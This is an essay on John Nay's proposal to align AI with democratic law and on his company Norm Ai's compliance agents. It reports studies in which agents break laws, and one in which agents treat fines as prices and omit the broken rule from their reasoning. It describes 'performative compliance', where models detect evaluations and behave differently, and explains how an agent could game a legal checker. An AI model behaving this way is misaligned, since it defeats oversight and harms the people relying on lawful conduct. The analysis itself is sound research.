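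Cheaper lobbying could also help charities and ordinary citizens who cannot afford a professional lobbyist. Nay therefore asks where to draw the line between a useful tool and an AI contribution to lawmaking, and whether lobbyists should have to disclose more, but he does not settle either question. His alignment proposal is incomplete without answers, because a model trained on statutes cannot distinguish the clauses that AI suggested from those that people did.

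### Understanding the law and acting on it

Nay made a bolder claim in forum posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. He argued that an AGI is less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, if it understands democratic law. He wrote this as an inequality:

P(catastrophe | AGI that understands democratic law) < P(catastrophe | AGI)

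The right-hand side is an average over AGIs that understand the law and those that do not. If 99% of possible AGIs would understand the law, the two sides can differ by at most one percentage point, however dangerous the remaining 1% are. Since Nay wrote, models have learned a great deal of law from general training, so an AGI that did not understand the law now seems unlikely, and the inequality could be true without being very reassuring.

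Nay's supporting argument is about an AGI that follows the spirit of the law, which would reduce the risk much more than an AGI that only understands the law. A reader objected under one of the posts that an AGI could understand the law without following it. Nay did not claim that alignment would be easy. He argued that even readers who disagreed about the risk should want AI to understand law, because he saw no other legitimate source of society's values.

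In a footnote to the journal article, Nay treats two related dangers as a separate problem. A system may seek power by gathering resources and influence, or it may lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He later says that law can govern AI more easily if AI understands it, provided that the AI's dishonesty and power-seeking stay the same. This is a major condition because a dishonest system could use legal knowledge to avoid getting caught.

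Hernandez Delgado calls one form of this danger "performative compliance", in which a system obeys the law when it detects a test and behaves differently once oversight weakens. She points to experiments in which models recognised they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass. She concludes that developers would need monitoring after deployment as well as legal benchmarks.

Recent tests have found that AI agents often break laws even without any sign of such a strategy. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *EU-Agent-Bench*, gave seven models 600 ordinary workplace requests that an agent could carry out legally or illegally under European Union law. The subjects included data protection, discrimination and consumer rights. The models acted legally in 38% to 55% of the trials that counted. Adding the relevant legal text and an instruction to comply made almost no difference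 to the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores are rough because the researchers discarded trials in which a model did not use the necessary tool, which removed about 70% of the trials in one category.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) shows more clearly why agents break the law. The researchers asked 11 models to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations, and gave 176 people the same tasks. Half of the pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and each file carried a notice of its copyright status. The table shows how often the models and the people chose a copyrighted picture, as a range across models and tasks.

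| Instruction | People | Proprietary models | Open-weights models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 33–40% | 38–44% | 45–50% |
| Respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–18% | 18–25% |
| Hurry | 33–39% | 40–48% | 48–55% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 46–50% | 20–38% | 52–67% |

People and models did about equally badly when nobody mentioned copyright. The reminder almost eliminated violations by people but left a substantial number by models. Hui and colleagues examined 100 of the models' violations. In about 45, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25, it read the notice but lost track of it or assumed that the user had already obtained permission. It recognised the legal risk and put the user's wishes first in only about 10. Most of these failures look more like carelessness than defiance, and better training might correct them.

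*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 12 models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. An invented state regulation required certified suppliers for large orders. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Across conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. The agents committed more than 6,000 violations and mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning in 96% of them, so few of the violations came from overlooking it.

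When the prompt stated only the requirement, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where a fine for collecting children late made more parents late because they treated it as a price.

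This result is awkward for Nay, who wants AI systems to infer how much a society cares about a rule from the size of the penalty for breaking it. A model that took a small, rarely enforced fine as a sign of indifference would choose the cheap supplier, as would Holmes's bad man or a model that had calculated the expected cost. A system therefore needs to learn that a rule can bind it even when the penalty is small, and it cannot learn this from records of penalties alone.

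These tests show that stating a law in a prompt is often not enough to make an agent obey it. But none of them used models trained on legal rewards, as Nay proposed, and none included the strongest models of late 2026, so they cannot show that his training would fail.

### Courts as the final judges

Each of these experiments relied on researchers who knew the right answer. It is less clear who could judge a system much more intelligent than any person. Nay argues that courts could, because they have the final say in legal disputes. If such a system instead defended its conduct with an ethical argument too complex for people to follow, nobody outside the system would have the authority to settle the matter.

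This is an advantage of law over ethics, but a court needs evidence and usually rules after the harm, which is too late to prevent the catastrophes that Nay's forum posts were about. The purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues tested mostly mentioned in writing the rule they had broken, but they left it out in 1.6% to 7.4% of violations, depending on the model. The two models with the highest rates of omission were among the four that complied most often, so a court could not infer from a good compliance record that an agent's reasoning was complete.

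## Norm Ai and the turn to separate legal AI systems

The agents that broke rules in these experiments had to both do a job and obey the law. A developer could instead give the job to one AI system and have another check its work against the law. Norm Ai, which Nay founded in July 2023, sells systems that do this kind of checking. At first, they mainly checked work done by people.

### From compliance software to a law firm

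*Building Regulatory AI Agents* (Nay, 2024) introduced Norm Ai as an answer to two problems. The first is that companies struggle to comply with American federal regulations, which contain more than a million restrictive words, up from 400,000 fifty years earlier. The second, which Nay calls the "societal-AI alignment problem", is that AI systems are becoming more autonomous and need limits that reflect the views of society rather than those of a small group. He proposed to solve both by turning regulations into AI agents. At the time, these agents mostly worked alongside companies' compliance teams.

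Much of Norm Ai's money has come from large financial institutions, which are also the kind of company it serves. The investment firm Coatue led an $11.1 million round in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone, Vanguard Invest Funds in Compliance AI Startup* (2025). PYMNTS's *Norm Ai Raises $27 Million for AI-Powered Regulatory Compliance Platform* reported a further round that June. In March 2025, the company announced another $48 million from investors including funds tied to Vanguard, Blackstone and Citi. Blackstone added $50 million in November 2025, according to LawNext. Khosla Ventures then led a $120 million round that valued the company at $1.2 billion. By 7 July 2026, Norm Ai had raised more than $260 million in total, according to Dotson's *Norm Ai nabs $120M at $1.2B valuation* (2026).

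In November 2025, Norm Ai announced an investment from Blackstone and an affiliated law firm, Norm Law. AI agents write first drafts and lawyers supervise and review them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Sidley Leader Embraces 'Future,' Joining AI Law Firm*. Norm Law charges by outcome instead of by the hour (Dina, *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation*, 2026). Mike Schmidtberger, a former chairman of the law firm Sidley Austin, became Norm Law's chairman in January 2026. By August, the firm had opened an office in Washington, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office* (2026).

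Norm Ai's own figures suggest that large institutions use its agents widely. The company's *Norm Law* (2026) says that it had deployed thousands of agents and that its platform covered institutions managing over $30 trillion. *Agentic Law*, the company's home page, raised the figure to $35 trillion by October 2026. These sums show how large the clients are but not how much they use the agents. A client with a trillion dollars might use them for all its advertisements or for very few.

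Blackstone has invested in Norm Ai and is a client of Norm Law, and its in-house lawyers are helping to build the firm. It also has a strong reason to want cheaper lawyers. LLRX's *When Your Biggest Client Starts Eating Your Firm* reports that Blackstone paid one law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, $101.3 million in 2024 and $87.8 million in 2025. Blackstone's support shows that a major buyer of legal services expects the agents to be useful, but it is not an independent test of how well they work.

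### How a compliance agent works

Nay describes the method in an interview in Norm Ai's *What is a Regulatory AI Agent?* (2025). His example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) marketing rule, which governs how investment advisers advertise. He recalls it being about 430 pages long.

Norm Ai's staff, whom the company calls "legal engineers", first break the regulation into its separate requirements and arrange these in a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. They have legal or regulatory training but do not need to program, because they can build an agent by clicking and dragging. They can also convert a client's own policies. The company's specialised computer language produces a version of the regulation that people can read and software can run.

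A user submits a document. AI makes a specific determination at each point in the tree, and the agent then reports whether the document complies. If it does not, the agent explains why and suggests how to fix it.

The following example is invented, since Nay does not work through a real document in the interview. Suppose an adviser submits a brochure that advertises a 12% return before fees. The marketing rule allows this only if the advertisement shows the return after fees at least as prominently. The tree might have three questions: whether the brochure shows a return, whether that return is before fees, and whether the return after fees appears with it. The agent would answer yes, yes and no, and recommend adding the missing figure.

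The line about risks is harder to assess because it falls under a standard. An advertisement that discusses benefits must also treat the material risks in a "fair and balanced" way. The agent has to judge whether one line is enough, and a compliance officer might disagree. Because the agent gives its reasons, she can see which requirement the agent flagged as unmet before deciding whether to publish.

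How much people decide depends on how the client uses the agent. Bain Capital Ventures' *Norm Ai Is Using AI to Clean Up the 'Sludge'*, a page by one of the company's investors, describes three levels. At the lowest, the agent finds problems and people work out how to fix them. At the next, the agent also lists the fixes, as in the brochure example, and people make them. At the highest, the agent makes the changes itself. The investor expects customers to move up gradually.

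The design resembles the mixture of rules and standards that Nay recommended in his research, because people write the structure and a trained model makes the judgements. It also has a weakness he saw in rules, since the agent will not check for a requirement that the legal engineers leave out. But another lawyer can read the tree and notice the gap, which would be much harder with a model that had learned the regulation from thousands of examples.

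Norm Ai calls its agents' determinations "highly reliable", but its explanation of the method gives no accuracy figure and mentions no outside evaluation. A buyer would need to know how often an agent approves an unlawful document and how often it objects to a lawful one. False alarms matter because a compliance team that receives too many may start to ignore the warnings.

### A narrower aim

In his 2023 article, Nay wrote that the most ambitious goal of his project was to embed legal concepts and standards "into AI". In his October 2025 paper, he ended the same sentence with "into specialized Legal AI and Regulatory AI systems". In the conclusion, he added that these systems should act as guardrails for other AI agents and follow the spirit of the law. He mentioned Norm Ai only in the author note, but the new goal is close to what the company sells.

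Most of the 2025 paper is a shortened version of the earlier article. Nay left out the sections on testing a model's legal understanding and on using legal data and lawyers' feedback to improve models. He also left out his list of three requirements for an alignment framework, although he still objects that ethics fails the "first" and "second". His claim in 2023 that law "uniquely fulfills" the requirements became the more cautious claim in 2025 that it "uniquely has the potential" to address the alignment problem.

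Nay still argues that democratic law should be the target of AI alignment, and he keeps the discussions of reward functions, incomplete contracts and fiduciary duty. These discussions explain why an AI agent should learn from law how to serve people, but not why the legal knowledge should be in a separate system, a change Nay does not discuss.

The footnotes of the 2023 article already contained the idea of a separate system. Under one of them, developers could demonstrate legal understanding in a specialised system available to guide the main one, rather than in the main system. Two more footnotes cite a 2016 article by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist. The Etzionis wanted to divide AI into operational programs, which do the work, and "AI Guardians", which supervise and audit those programs to keep their decisions legal. They thought people might have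 little choice but to use AI to check AI, and that the Guardians would have to become smarter as the operational programs did.

Nay originally distinguished his proposal from the Etzionis', saying that he was concerned with AI systems demonstrating their own legal understanding. His company has since moved much closer to their plan. In the 2024 essay, he expected Norm Ai's agents to soon check the actions of other AI agents, and argued that this would help with society-AI alignment because public policies reflect "our society's collective will". Vanderbilt Law School's *Converting Regulations into AI Agents* describes a lecture in which he contrasted business agents, which handle work such as marketing and customer service, with the regulatory agents that monitor them. By July 2026, the company told Dotson that legal teams were increasingly using its agents to check other legal AI agents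 before a person reviewed the work.

### Checking an agent from outside

A separate checker partly avoids the objection that an AI system may understand the law and not care about it, if the business agent cannot act without the checker's approval. A checker whose only task was to confirm the licence or the certificate might have stopped many of the violations in *Copyright-Bench* and the purchasing experiment. A separate checker can also supervise models from different developers, and when a regulation changes, lawyers can revise the checker without retraining those models.

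But the checker's approval is only a proxy for obeying the law, much as the trainers' approval was a proxy for grasping the ball. If a marketing agent rewrites each rejected advertisement until the checker accepts it, it may learn to write honest advertisements, or it may find misleading phrases that the checker misses. The better the agent is at writing, the more of these phrases it is likely to find, so the Etzionis have good reason to demand that Guardians keep improving. A checker also cannot review anything that isn't submitted to it. If the business agent makes an unlawful promise to a client by telephone and submits only the brochure, the checker may correctly approve the brochure and miss the promise.

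A checker is also a poor substitute for a loyal adviser. An agent built from the marketing rule would approve an accurate, balanced advertisement for a fund even if the fund was wrong for the client who received the ad. A loyal adviser would not have sent it to her. Norm Ai could build another agent to check advice against fiduciary duty, but the adviser would still be trying to sell the fund, and the checker would have to stop it. Nay originally wanted the adviser itself to learn the duty.

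### How much of the proposal Norm Ai carries out

The table compares Nay's original proposal with the company's account of its compliance agents.

| Part of the proposal | Norm Ai's compliance agents |
|---|---|
| Use of legal texts | Yes: legal engineers convert regulations into decision trees |
| Feedback from legal experts | Yes: lawyers help build the agents, then supervise and correct them |
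| Legal reasoning about standards | Yes: agents judge documents against standards as well as rules |
| Fiduciary loyalty in general-purpose models | No: the agents check work against particular requirements |
| Society's values learned from legislation | No: people select the regulations, and the agents apply them |

The last gap is the largest, because a compliance agent works only where somebody has identified a rule.

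There is still a reasonable case that this work builds towards alignment. For law to guide AI, somebody has to turn long regulations into a form that AI can apply and people can check. Norm Ai pays lawyers to do this and, according to Bloomberg Law, employs more than 30. The American Arbitration Association's *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?* says Norm Ai's agents can also learn from earlier legal matters, which is closer to Nay's idea of learning from legal practice. Clients pay because they want to avoid penalties, as Nay predicted. As businesses hand more work to AI agents, Norm Ai's product could restrain more of them.

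Norm Ai describes its vision as "AI aligned with democratically-determined law". In April 2026 it announced a research arm, the Legal AGI Lab, to study how human law can govern AI agents. The lab could work on the parts of Nay's proposal that Norm Ai's product does not implement.

On present evidence, the stronger case is that Norm Ai sells ordinary regulatory software. Checking advertisements is useful to a bank regardless of any link to alignment, and other companies sell AI to the same departments. *Narrative raises $30M for AI that learns compliance teams' judgment* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 2 December that Narrative, a New York startup, had raised $30 million for AI that learns how banks' compliance teams weigh risk. In one respect, Narrative's method is closer to Nay's early research than Norm Ai's decision trees are, because its system learns from people's judgement. But it learns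 how much risk a bank will accept, which may be more than the public would accept.

Norm Ai's clients have similar interests. A client wants to know whether a regulator will object to a brochure, and has little reason to pay for advice on whether society would approve of it. Norm Ai's work is most closely linked to alignment when its agents supervise other AI agents. The company has said only that this use is increasing, which could mean a few trials or a large part of its business. Even widespread use would support the Etzionis' plan more than Nay's original hypothesis, because it would not show that a general-purpose model serves people better after learning the law.

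Norm Ai has also begun to help shape the law. In July 2026, Delaware proposed a new type of company for autonomous AI agents. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes the proposal as potentially one of the first formal legal frameworks for commerce by such agents. According to Norm Ai, Delaware's Secretary of State engaged it to help create the framework, and they propose to test it in a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try new arrangements under supervision. Norm Ai's role is consistent with Nay's demand that only human institutions make law, as long as Delaware's officials and legislators make the decisions. But Norm Ai sells supervision for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how much supervision the new law requires.
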